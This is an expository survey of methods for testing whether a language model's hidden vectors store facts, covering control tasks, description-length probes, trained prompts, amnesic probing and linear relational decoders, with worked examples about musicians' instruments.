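The large probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the linear one on real tags and 21.6 points more accurate on random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helps it memorise. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to limit probes at the time, but it left the large probe's selectivity (its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones) at 4.1.

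Hewitt and Liang also ran probes on a model whose layers above the word vectors were untrained. A linear probe scored 96.3% on this model and 96.6% on ELMo's second trained layer, so accuracy alone shows almost no gain from training. But selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained model and 31.4 on the trained layer, which suggests that the probe relied less on word identity when it read the trained vectors.

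The method is still in use, for example on part-of-speech probes in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025). But *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes what the score means. Its prompt-based probe got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. By this measure it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions the assumption that success on random labels can only come from the probe. The objection is reasonable, because a random tag depends on which word it is assigned to, and the model's vectors make some words easier to identify than others.

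### Random labels in a test of facts

Control tasks help less with facts than with grammar. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can do better than chance on random labels only for words that also occur in its training set. A careful test of facts uses different subjects for training and testing, so the control probe can do no better than always giving the most common label.

In the invented example of the 200 test musicians, the probe was right about the instrument for 70%, and always answering "guitar" was right for 45%. If the tester gives every musician a random instrument in the same proportions, the control probe will score about 45%, and selectivity will be about 25 points. That equals the probe's lead over always answering "guitar", so the control adds no information.

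Random labels also break every link between names and objects. A probe that has learned which names go with which nationality will do well on the real labels and badly on the random ones, so its selectivity will be high even if the model stores none of the facts. High selectivity therefore doesn't establish that the vectors encode a fact, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, takes it to mean that they encode the property.

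A better control shuffles the real labels within groups. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict whether patching in a vector from the model's written reasoning will succeed. Vectors from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only the position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among vectors at the same position and trains control probes on the shuffled labels. It scores each probe by the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by 0.284 on average for Llama and 0.263 for Qwen.

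A tester could do the same with facts by shuffling objects among subjects that share a trait that might help someone guess the object. Suppose the 200 musicians divide by genre as follows, and the training set has the same proportions.

| Genre | Guitar | Drums | Bass | Piano | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 75 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 120 |
| Jazz | 15 | 20 | 20 | 25 | 80 |

The tester shuffles the instruments among the rock musicians, and separately among the jazz musicians. A control probe that can read genre from the vectors will learn to answer "guitar" for rock and "piano" for jazz. It will be right for 75 + 25 = 100 musicians, or 50%. The real probe is right for 140, so

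selectivity = 70% − 50% = 20 points

Genre therefore explains 10 correct answers beyond the 90 that always answering "guitar" would get, which leaves 40 of the 140 unexplained. The tester can repeat the shuffle within narrower groups, such as rock musicians of one nationality and decade, though groups of two or three would be too small to shuffle usefully. The more of the probe's lead that remains, the harder it is to attribute to guessing from general traits.

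*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021), an earlier test of geographic facts, shuffled labels across the whole dataset instead. It repeated this ten times and averaged the results, so its control covers the frequency of each label but not regularities between countries. For tasks where the probe predicts a number, it reports

error reduction = 1 − (probe's error ÷ control's error)

A probe that is off by 300 km on average, when its control is off by 1,200 km, has an error reduction of 0.75.

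### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was for a probe to learn the task. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures this by treating the probe as a way to compress the labels. In its setup, Alice has the vectors and the labels, Bob has only the vectors, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit at 50% and 2 bits at 25%.

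Bob doesn't have the probe, so its cost has to count too. In the simpler of their two methods, called online coding, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first block without a probe. Both then train the same probe on the labels sent so far, and Alice uses it to compress the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(next block's labels, given their vectors and the probe trained so far)

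Suppose Alice sends the instrument of each of the 800 training musicians, and there are four possible instruments. She sends the first 100 at 2 bits each, the next 100 at an average of 1.6 bits, the next 200 at 1.4 and the last 400 at 1.2. The total is 200 + 160 + 280 + 480 = 1,120 bits. Sending all 800 at 2 bits each would take 1,600 bits, and a code based only on how common each instrument is would take about 1,490. A probe that needs many examples to do well has a long code, even if its final accuracy is high.

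Voita and Titov's other method, variational coding, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights and removes units that the probe doesn't need. The table shows the results for a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on the same grammar task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
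| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kbits | 267 kbits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kbits | 470 kbits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kbits | 612 kbits |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but it needs a much longer code for the random tags. Across ten probe sizes at this layer, accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly in eight cases, while code length ranked them correctly in all ten. At layer 1, the method cut the probe's hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

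Code length also separates trained models from untrained ones more clearly than accuracy does. A probe for part-of-speech tags scored 97.8% on ELMo's trained first layer and 95.7% when the weights above the word vectors were random. The online code was about 50% longer for the random weights, at 294 kbits compared with 192.

For facts, a short code shows that the link between vectors and objects is simple, which rules out a probe that memorises thousands of cases. But the link between Italian names and Italy is simple too, so a short code alone doesn't show that the model stores anything about a particular person. The useful comparison is with the code length for the same objects when the probe has only the names, or the vectors of an untrained model. If names alone brought the musicians' code down to 1,150 bits, the model's vectors would have saved only 30 more bits. Researchers still use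 description-length probes on other questions, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) describes both coding methods.

### Prompts that learn the answers

The best evidence of a probe supplying facts comes from a probe in the form of a prompt. Jiang and colleagues raised BERT's score on the benchmark from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, known as LAMA, by finding better wordings. Later methods trained the prompt itself, using up to 1,000 facts per relation from outside the benchmark. AutoPrompt searches for five tokens that make BERT more likely to give the right objects for the training facts, and often settles on gibberish. OptiPrompt, by Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, drops words altogether. It places a few vectors around the subject's name and adjusts them by gradient descent, leaving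 BERT's weights alone, to minimise

loss = −(average over training facts of log P(right object | subject, prompt vectors))

Hand-written prompts recovered 31.1% of LAMA's facts, Jiang and colleagues' prompts 34.1%, AutoPrompt 42.2% and OptiPrompt 48.6%. If each score is a lower bound on what BERT stores, then BERT stores at least 48.6% of these facts. This inference relies on premise 2. The benchmark contained none of the training facts, and learning that Dante was born in Florence should not help anyone guess where John Donne was born.

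Zhong and colleagues tested this assumption by trying to predict the facts without BERT. Giving the most common object in the training facts for each relation was right 17.3% of the time. They then used a Naive Bayes classifier, which scores each object o by how often it occurs in the training facts and how often it goes with each token w of the subject's name:

score(o) = P(o | relation) × P(o | w₁) × P(o | w₂) × …

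This got 24.6% of answers right. It got 62.0% of manufacturers right, for instance by learning that Chevrolet makes cars with "Chevrolet" in their names, and 59.6% of memberships, because organisations with "football" in their names tend to belong to FIFA.

"Factual Probing Is [MASK]" also trained prompts on a BERT with random weights, which stores no facts. On a slightly smaller version of the benchmark, the paper's method, OptiPrompt, got 19.9% of the facts right with the random model and 50.8% with the real one. Most of the random model's correct answers came from repeating the most common answer for a relation. In these data, 60% of native languages are French and 72% of the places in the continent relation are in Antarctica.

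Subtracting the random model's 19.9% from the real BERT's 50.8% doesn't reliably measure how much BERT stores. The result, 30.9%, is almost the same as the 30.6% that hand-written prompts recovered from the real BERT on these facts, which would suggest that OptiPrompt's whole advantage came from its training set. But the subtraction may remove too much, because BERT may also store some of the facts that a random model can guess. It can also remove too little. AutoPrompt recovered nothing from the random model, yet for six relations its prompts made the real BERT give the most common answer more than 95% of the time. One of these prompts, "explorers voting municipal → consecrated ___", produced "bishop" as the position held by every person in the test.

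Zhong and colleagues therefore divided the benchmark into easy and hard facts. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of two versions of BERT trained on the facts could predict it. One version started with all its weights random, and the other with only its word vectors random. This gave 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones.

| Facts | Hand-written | Jiang and colleagues | AutoPrompt | OptiPrompt |
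|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 41.5% | 47.0% | 68.2% | 75.6% |
| Hard | 24.3% | 25.6% | 26.7% | 33.0% |

AutoPrompt beats the hand-written prompts by 26.7 points on easy facts but by only 2.4 on hard ones, so nearly all of its apparent gain is on facts that a tester could predict without using BERT's knowledge. OptiPrompt gains 8.7 points on the hard facts, which is better evidence that it brings out stored facts that hand-written prompts miss. Zhong and colleagues caution that some hard facts may be predictable from patterns in the training data that their three models missed.

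The averages hide large differences between relations. For instruments, OptiPrompt raised accuracy from 7.6% to 23.6%, but on the hard instrument facts it lowered accuracy from 7.5% to 1.4%, as we would expect if it usually gives the most common answer. AutoPrompt's prompt for this relation does this by answering "piano". For religion, OptiPrompt raised accuracy on hard facts from 1.4% to 53.0%. The hand-written prompt probably scored so low because it drew the wrong kind of word from BERT, and training fixed that.

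Even an ordinary-looking prompt can be fitted to the distribution of answers. Jiang and colleagues' method changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a", which raised the share of people for whom BERT answered "bishop" from 9.5% to 50.9%. "Bishop" was the correct answer for 27.3%. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of such tests, concludes that it remains unclear whether trained prompts leak new knowledge into the model, and recommends that testers account for the distribution of facts in the benchmark.

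### Separating subjects and objects

Zhong and colleagues' results show that keeping the test facts out of the training set isn't enough. Gekhman and colleagues' definition of knowledge requires this separation, and they also ask only about relations whose objects are hard to guess. Two of these relations, manufacturer and record label, were among the more predictable ones in LAMA. Naive Bayes got 62.0% of manufacturers right, and OptiPrompt got 37.5% of record labels right with a random BERT by always giving the same label. LAMA includes only single-token objects, which favours well-known companies, so the figures for Gekhman and colleagues' questions may be much lower. Running a name-only baseline on their questions would test this.

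A tester can also separate the parts of names so that no surname or brand occurs in both the training and test sets. The probe then can't answer test questions by learning that anything called Chevrolet is made by Chevrolet. A tester who removes the questions that names give away still has to account for common answers. On Poerner and colleagues' filtered version of LAMA, giving the most common object for each relation scored 23.8%, while hand-written prompts scored 21.8%.

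If no object in the test set was a training label, the probe gains nothing from knowing which answers are common, and Naive Bayes has no counts to use. This test works only for probes that predict the answer's vector, and such a probe may still learn to copy. From training examples such as "BMW E9" and BMW, it could learn that the maker's name is usually inside the product's name, and then answer "Porsche" for "Porsche Cayenne" without using any facts stored in the weights. Separating the training and test objects can also cause false negatives, because a probe may fail to extend what it learned about guitarists and drummers to harpists, even if the model represents all three in a similar way.

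### Can a vector contain more than the name?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to the whole effort of separating what the probe learned from what the vectors contain. They define what a probe measures as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the vector R reduces uncertainty about the label T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

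H(T) is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the vector is known. The difference between them is the information the vector carries about the label. Calculating it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has, and *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) calls it intractable. A probe gives a lower limit, because its predictions cannot be better than the true probabilities, and a better probe gives a closer limit. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex, and that there is no difference between a probe learning a task and the vectors encoding it.

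Their main result follows from the data-processing inequality, a theorem that processing data can lose information about a label but never add any.

1. A model computes its vectors from a sentence S, so the vectors contain no more information about the label than the sentence: I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R).
2. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same vectors, so in principle one could recover the sentence from the vectors.
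3. Recovering the sentence is also processing, so the sentence contains no more information than the vectors: I(T; R) ≥ I(T; S).
4. The two amounts are therefore equal, whatever the model has learned.

If a name picks out one musician, and he has one main instrument, then the name determines the instrument. The vector for "Bobby Paterson" in an untrained model identifies the name, so in this sense it contains full information about his instrument, and the vector in the best model of 2026 contains no more.

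Pimentel and colleagues also criticise control tasks. Random tags can only be memorised, so the best possible probe is a lookup table that gives each known word its tag and each new word the most common tag. If 3% of the test words are new, and the most common tag covers 14% of those, the table scores 1 − 0.03 × 0.86 = 97.4%. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and they see no reason to penalise memorisation, which people also rely on to learn words.

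"Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" measures how much a model's vectors add to a simpler description of the input, instead of using random labels. The gain is the uncertainty about the correct label given the simpler description, minus the uncertainty given the model's vectors. The paper compares a multilingual version of BERT with fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. For English parts of speech, fastText left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.23, a gain of 0.16 bits out of a total of 3.61. BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages. In labeling the grammatical relation between two words, it did better in all eleven, but by at most about 12% of the total uncertainty.

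In Turkish, probes were left with 0.36 bits of uncertainty about parts of speech when they used BERT's vectors and 0.23 when they used fastText's. In theory, BERT should leave no more uncertainty than fastText, because its vectors also identify the word. Pimentel and colleagues explain that their probes had too little training data to approach the ideal. The same is true of every probe anyone trains, so a probe's result depends on how easily it can use the vectors as well as on what they contain. Pimentel and colleagues accept that a model may make information easier to extract, and recommend that researchers define ease of extraction precisely. Voita and Titov's code length is one such definition, since it measures how much data or how large a probe it takes to extract the labels.

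In a test of facts, the more basic reply is that a perfect probe would have to contain the right object for every name. The vector adds nothing to the name only because such a probe already has all the facts. A linear probe trained on 800 musicians has no facts about Paterson. If it can read his instrument from his vector but not from his name or from an untrained model's vector, the trained weights must have contributed something. The theorem doesn't undermine this inference, but it does show that "the vector contains the fact" means little unless the tester also specifies the probe and its training set. Pimentel and colleagues' advice to use the best probe available is wrong for this purpose, because the best probe may be the one that already contains the most facts.

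### Decodable and used

Even if a probe passes all these controls, and the trained weights did put the instrument into Paterson's vector, the model may never use that information. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses the properties that probes can read. They removed each property and checked whether BERT got worse at predicting words.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property, such as part of speech, from BERT's vectors.
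2. Remove from every vector the directions that the probe relies on. For a single direction w of length 1, the new vector is h − (w · h)w.
3. Train a new probe on the new vectors and remove its directions too. Repeat until a probe does at most one point better than always giving the most common label.
4. Let BERT predict words from the altered vectors.
5. As a control, remove the same number of random directions and compare.

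The table gives results for BERT's last layer. Word prediction starts at about 94%, because BERT could see the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
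| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

BERT needs part-of-speech information to predict words. A probe can tell quite well whether a word begins a phrase, but removing this information doesn't worsen BERT's predictions, so BERT doesn't use it at this layer. When BERT had to predict a hidden word instead, removing the phrase-start information lowered its score by less than one point. The result for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing that information meant removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors, and removing any 738 nearly destroys its predictions.

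Across six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much BERT's predictions depended on it. Six is a small sample, but the phrase results alone show that a probe's accuracy doesn't always reflect how much BERT uses a property.

The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and the directions it removes may carry other properties too. Later layers can also restore what the tester has removed. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers came within 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. A model whose behavior doesn't change after the removal may therefore still be using the property.

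With facts, requiring the model to use the information would defeat the purpose of the test, because in a recall failure the vector may carry an object that has no effect on the answer. If a tester removed "bass" from Paterson's vector and the model still answered "guitar", the result would fit a recall failure and a false positive from the probe equally well.

A tester can get around this by starting with musicians whose instruments the model names correctly. If removing the probe's directions stops the model from naming those instruments, and removing random directions doesn't, the probe reads information the model uses to answer correctly. The tester can then apply the same probe to Paterson and others the model gets wrong. If the probe finds the right instruments for them, by a margin that names and genres can't explain, a recall failure becomes the better explanation. The tester still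 has to assume that the directions mean the same thing in the vectors of musicians the model gets wrong.

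## Linear decoders for a single relation

Testers train a probe on answers, so it can give answers it learned in training instead of reading them from the language model. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that needs almost no such training. It derives the map from subject to object from the language model itself, by measuring how the model's output responds to small changes in the subject representation. The result is a linear relational decoder, which consists of one matrix and one constant vector for each relation. The decoder for "plays the instrument" should turn the vector at "Miles Davis" into a prediction of "trumpet", and should work equally well for musicians who weren't used to build it.

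### From a model to a matrix

Take the prompt "Miles Davis plays the". Let s be the vector at the last token of the name after some early or middle layer. Let o be the vector at the final token after the last layer. If the rest of the prompt, c, stays fixed, everything the model does in between is a function from one vector to the other:

o = F(s, c)

F runs through many layers of attention and MLPs, so it isn't linear. But a smooth function is nearly linear over short distances. Around a particular vector s₀, its first-order approximation is

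F(s, c) ≈ F(s₀, c) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b, where b = F(s₀, c) − Ws₀

W is the Jacobian, the matrix of the derivatives of F at s₀. Suppose the vectors were single numbers. If the model turns s₀ = 2 into 5, and its output rises by 3 for each unit increase in s, then W = 3 and b = 5 − 3 × 2 = −1. For s = 3, the approximation gives 3 × 3 − 1 = 8. In GPT-J, the model used in most of the experiments, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

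The approximation holds near the vector for Miles Davis, but other musicians' vectors may be far from it. Hernandez and colleagues hypothesise that for some relations F curves so little that one W and one b work for every subject.

1. Draw eight subjects whose objects are on record.
2. For each subject, write a prompt that starts with the other seven as complete sentences, such as "Carol Jantsch plays the tuba", and ends with the subject's own sentence, cut off before the object.
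3. Run the model, save the subject's vector sᵢ and the output vector F(sᵢ, cᵢ), and compute the Jacobian Jᵢ at sᵢ.
4. Average over the eight examples:

W = mean of Jᵢ

b = mean of (F(sᵢ, cᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ)

An ordinary regression would have to estimate nearly 17 million entries of W from eight pairs of vectors. A Jacobian contains far more information than one pair because it describes how the model's output changes when the input changes in any direction. Hernandez and colleagues fitted a regression to eight examples for comparison, and it matched the model's answers less often than their decoder did.

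The averaged W tends to move the output too little. For the sports that athletes play, the real change in output between two subjects was about 2.5 times as large as W predicted, and for capitals it was 4.2 times as large. Part of the reason is layer normalization, a step that rescales vectors inside the model, so that their length has little effect on what follows. Hernandez and colleagues therefore multiply W by a factor β:

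decoder(s) = βWs + b

They used β = 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J. With β = 1, the decoder's top token matched the model's for 43% of subjects, averaged over relations, and with β = 2.25 it matched for 59%. At β = 0, the decoder gives the same answer for every subject, yet it still matched 17% of the time.

The best layer to take s from differs between relations. Hernandez and colleagues tried each one and kept the layer at which editing the model with the decoder worked best. Of 28 layers, this was layer 9 for instruments, layer 3 for capitals and layer 10 for a country's largest city. For sports, the decoder matched the model well from layer 7 to layer 17, after which the match dropped abruptly. They suggest that in later layers the vector at the end of the name stops describing the athlete and starts predicting the next word. In support of this, the drop disappeared when they removed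 the words between name and answer, so that the prompt read "LeBron James basketball Roger Federer tennis Lionel Messi" and the next word was the sport.

### Miles Davis and Cat Stevens

To decode Miles Davis's instrument, the tester takes the vector at the end of his name after layer 9, multiplies it by 2.25W, adds b, and passes the result to the model's last step, which ranks the vocabulary. If "trumpet" comes first and the model also completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet", the decoder counts as faithful for this subject. A decoder's *faithfulness* is the share of new subjects for which its top token matches the model's.

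A faithful decoder might still rely on information that the model does not use. Hernandez and colleagues therefore invert the decoder to change the model's output.

1. Take a second musician, Cat Stevens, for whom the model answers "guitar". Call his vector s′ and the output vector o′.
2. If the decoder is right about both men, then o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b. Subtracting one equation from the other removes b and gives s′ − s = (1/β)W⁻¹(o′ − o).
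3. Add this difference to Miles Davis's vector, patch the sum into the model in place of the original, and let the model finish the sentence.
4. Count the edit as a success if the next token is "guitar".

The decoder's *causality* is the share of edits that succeed. In practice, Hernandez and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β because larger edits work better. They also invert only the strongest directions of W (198 for instruments), since a full inverse would give the most weight to the weakest directions, which are mostly noise. Before the edit, GPT-J continued the sentence with "trumpet in his band". After it, the model wrote "guitar live with his band".

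### Which relations have a decoder

Hernandez and colleagues collected 47 relations, 26 of them factual. The others cover common sense, grammar and stereotypes, such as the gender a reader would expect of a nurse. They built each decoder 24 times from different random examples and averaged the scores. The table shows some of the factual relations in GPT-J.

| Relation | Different objects | Faithfulness | Successful edits |
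|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 92% | 99% |
| Country's capital | 24 | 88% | 99% |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 76% | 94% |
| Person's university | 69 | 64% | 91% |
| Musician's instrument | 6 | 59% | 76% |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 36% | 68% |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 21% | 49% |
| Person's father | 968 | 7% | 28% |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 6% | 31% |

The paper's main result is that faithfulness was above 60% for almost half of the relations. In its list of scores, only 7 of the 26 factual relations passed 60%, compared with 15 of the 20 others for which it gives GPT-J results. Many of the best decoders map an adjective to its superlative or a first name to a religion.

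None of the linear methods that Hernandez and colleagues tried exceeded 6% for company CEOs, at any layer. Yet GPT-J named 69 CEOs correctly according to the paper's main text, and an average of about 90 out of 298 according to an appendix. A tester who took the decoder's failure as a sign of missing knowledge would be wrong about nearly all the CEOs that GPT-J can name. The methods generally did worst on relations whose objects are people or companies. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such relations have too many possible objects for the model to encode linearly at one layer.

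In almost every relation, edits succeeded more often than the decoder matched the model. This makes sense because an edit only has to push the vector in roughly the right direction, and the model's later layers can then produce the intended object. A high causality score is good evidence that the model uses the directions in W, but it doesn't mean the decoder can name the object by itself.

The method causes some of the failures. Ravfogel and colleagues trained their probes on 80% of the subjects in each relation and found linear structure that the decoder built from eight examples had missed. But a larger training set also gives the probe more chances to learn the answers from the labels. Using only eight examples reduces that risk but produces many false negatives.

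### Frequent pairs and salient answers

Relations whose subjects and objects occur together more often in the training text tend to have better linear decoders. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) reports a correlation of 0.82 between these co-occurrence counts and causality. Linear decoders appeared in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, once a relation's subject-object pairs occurred together more than about 1,000 times on average. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. The paper doesn't claim that frequency causes the linear structure. A model can also answer correctly without that structure. For the constellations that stars belong to, accuracy was 84%, but only 44% of edits succeeded.

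Linear decoders are least likely to work for rare facts, which are the facts that most need testing. Calderon and colleagues found that strong models fail to recall rare facts much more often than popular ones.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) shows the same weakness within one relation. The experiment used 22 countries whose capital is not the largest city, and for which OLMo-3-7B names both cities correctly. The decoder for capitals got only 12 of the 22 right, although capitals are among the most linear relations known. It was right for 7 of the 9 countries from Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, but for only 5 of the 13 that Rohweder and colleagues added, which are rarer in text. For Kazakhstan, Tanzania and Vietnam it repeated the country's name. For Ivory Coast and Morocco it gave Paris, and for Switzerland,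 Geneva.

Rohweder and colleagues also asked why relations differ so much. In OLMo-3-7B, the decoder for capitals matched the model for 87.5% of countries, but the decoder for fathers matched it for only 7.5% of people. Their explanation is that the difference lies mainly in what the subject's vector already contains before anyone mentions a relation. To see this, they rewrite the decoder as

βWs + b = mean of [F(sᵢ) + βJᵢ(s − sᵢ)]

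where the sᵢ are the vectors of the example subjects. (Their version applies β inside b as well.) The first term is the average output for the examples, which is the same whatever subject the tester wants to decode. The second is the only one that depends on that subject.

The second term resembles the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. That lens averages Jacobians over many ordinary prompts and applies the result to an internal vector, to show which words the vector disposes the model to say. Rohweder and colleagues narrow it to one type of entity. Their *entity lens* takes the Jacobians from other entities of the same type in the neutral prompt "[name] is known for":

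lens(s) = mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

Subtracting sᵢ removes what the entities share, so Russia, compared with Spain and Italy, should bring up "vodka" and "Kremlin" but not "Europe". The lens uses no description of the relation and no examples of its objects. For each relation, Rohweder and colleagues recorded how highly the lens ranked the model's own answer for a typical subject. Across 28 relations, this score had a correlation of 0.74 with the decoder's faithfulness.

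So a decoder seems to work best for the things a subject is known for. Few people are known for their father, and OLMo-3-7B seldom mentioned the father when Rohweder and colleagues prompted it for open-ended text about a person. A model can store a father's name without making it very prominent in the vector, and then both the lens and the decoder would miss it.

The correlation is weaker elsewhere. In GPT-J it was 0.43, slightly below the 0.47 that Rohweder and colleagues got by passing the subject's vector to the model's last step. The correlation is also of little use for judging single facts. Within a relation, the correlation between the lens's ranking of the answer and the decoder's had a median of 0.24 and ranged from −0.40 to 0.66. The subtraction can also remove the answer. When all eight comparison subjects were French, the median rank of "French" as the native language of 61 other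 French speakers fell from 47th to 665th. A version without the subtraction kept it near 55th.

### Baiting the model into a falsehood

Hernandez and colleagues tested directly whether a decoder can find a fact that the model doesn't state. Their method, the *attribute lens*, applies the decoder for a relation to any internal vector and ranks the vocabulary by the result. They give the example of the prompt "Bill Bradley was a", which refers to a former senator who played basketball and went to Princeton. The lenses for sports and universities produce different attributes from the same vectors.

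For the test, they baited GPT-J into giving wrong answers. Each prompt in one set of 11,891 states a falsehood twice ("The capital city of England is Oslo") and leaves the model to complete the sentence a third time. Each prompt in a second set of the same size states the falsehood once and adds the instruction "Repeat exactly". They applied the lens to the last mention of the subject, here "England". The table shows how often the lens ranked the true object first, in the top two or in the top three.

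| Prompt | Ranking by | First | Top two | Top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | GPT-J's output | 2% | 33% | 41% |
| Falsehood stated twice | Attribute lens | 54% | 65% | 71% |
| Falsehood, then "Repeat exactly" | GPT-J's output | 3% | 17% | 25% |
| Falsehood, then "Repeat exactly" | Attribute lens | 63% | 73% | 78% |

The lens therefore ranked the true object first while the model output something else in 52 to 54% of the prompts that repeated a falsehood and 60 to 63% of the prompts with the instruction. The ranges allow for the few prompts in which the model also gave the true answer.

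The method succeeded here, since the vector at "England" kept the information about London while the prompt pushed the model towards Oslo. But Hernandez and colleagues used only facts that GPT-J states correctly without the bait, so asking the question plainly had already shown that the model stored them. The lens's first choice was wrong for 46% and 37% of these facts. The experiment measures how often the lens finds a stored fact, but not how often it reports one that is absent.

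The baited model is also quite different from one that fails to recall a fact. A model that completes the third copy of a sentence with "Oslo" is continuing a pattern, as it was trained to do. The true answer was among GPT-J's own top three tokens for 41% of the repeated falsehoods, so a tester who looked at those tokens would have found many of the same facts without a decoder.

### Using a decoder on facts the model gets wrong

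In the original study, GPT-J gave the right object for 4,652 of the 9,696 factual examples. Hernandez and colleagues evaluated their decoders only on the facts that the model got right, leaving out the other 5,044. A tester would look for recall failures among the excluded facts, so using a decoder on them is an extrapolation.

Even with more data, faithfulness would not identify recall failures, because it compares the decoder's output with the model's answer rather than the correct one. Suppose a model answers "guitar" for Bobby Paterson, the bassist of Love and Money. A perfectly faithful decoder also outputs "guitar". To reveal a recall failure, the decoder has to give the correct answer when the model does not.

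The derivation shows when this can happen. Hernandez and colleagues treat the model as a linear part plus an error term ε:

F(s, c) = Ws + b + ε(s)

If the decoder gives "bass" and the model gives "guitar", ε(s) has changed the linear part's correct answer. That would be a recall failure in which later layers replace an answer that the subject's vector already contains. If the decoder also gives "guitar", it can't detect the fact, even if the weights store it elsewhere. The baited prompts avoid this problem because the falsehood comes from the surrounding text, and the decoder describes how the model behaves without that text.

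A decoder that usually agrees with the model can find few recall failures, as the scores of Rohweder and colleagues show. They counted every subject, including those the model got wrong. Their decoder for sports matched OLMo-3-7B for 95% of 318 athletes, so it could find at most about 16 recall failures, even if it was right every time it disagreed with the model. Their decoder for fathers disagreed with the model 93% of the time but almost never gave the right father. A decoder can disagree with the model often, and be likely to be right when it does, only for relations between these extremes.

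Merullo and colleagues offer some support for extending the method to facts the model fails to state. Decoders built from examples the model had answered wrongly matched and steered the model about as well as those built from correct ones. So the map from subject to object seems to belong to the relation, and a wrong answer doesn't mean that the model has stopped using it. But these results don't show that the decoders corrected the model's mistakes.

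Experiments with small models also give reason to expect that the right answer is sometimes readable when a model gives a wrong one. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models that were too small to learn all 16 random facts about each of 4,096 subjects. In 78 to 84% of the errors, the model gave another attribute of the same subject, much as a model might give Paterson's birthplace when asked for his instrument. In the largest of these models, the right answer to a missed question typically ranked third out of 4,096, so the model had stored some information about the fact but couldn't separate it from the subject's other attributes. They did not test whether large pretrained models make the same kind of error, and a linear decoder might confuse the same attributes.

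### Answers that don't depend on the subject

A decoder uses far fewer labels than a probe, but it still needs some, since each of the eight prompts contains seven answers. If six instruments were equally common, eight random musicians would together play between four and five of them on average, so the prompts would already list most of the possible answers. For a relation like this, the decoder chooses from a short list and can do so partly by elimination.

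Rohweder and colleagues measured how much the constant vector b contributes to the decoder's accuracy. When they combined b from the decoder for capitals with W from the decoder for largest cities, the mixture still produced 12 of the 22 capitals. So b, which comes from the examples, sets the kind of answer the decoder gives. On its own, b produced none of the capitals, but it gave the right sport for 6 of 24 athletes and the right position for 7 of 24. When a relation has few objects, part of the score therefore does not depend on the subject.

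In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used regression to fit linear maps for 28 relations in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. The maps matched the models' answers 53 to 56% of the time, compared with 20% for always giving the model's most frequent answer.

Scoring only the first token inflates the numbers further. In Rohweder and colleagues' decoder experiments, OLMo-3-7B's answer to which university someone attended began with "University" for 54 of 91 people. A decoder that gave "University" for everyone would score 59%, the same as their decoder. Of the 69 universities in the dataset, 29 begin with that word. The same problem affects parents. When GPT-J's tokenizer splits the names of the 962 different mothers in the dataset into tokens, they have only 380 different first tokens.

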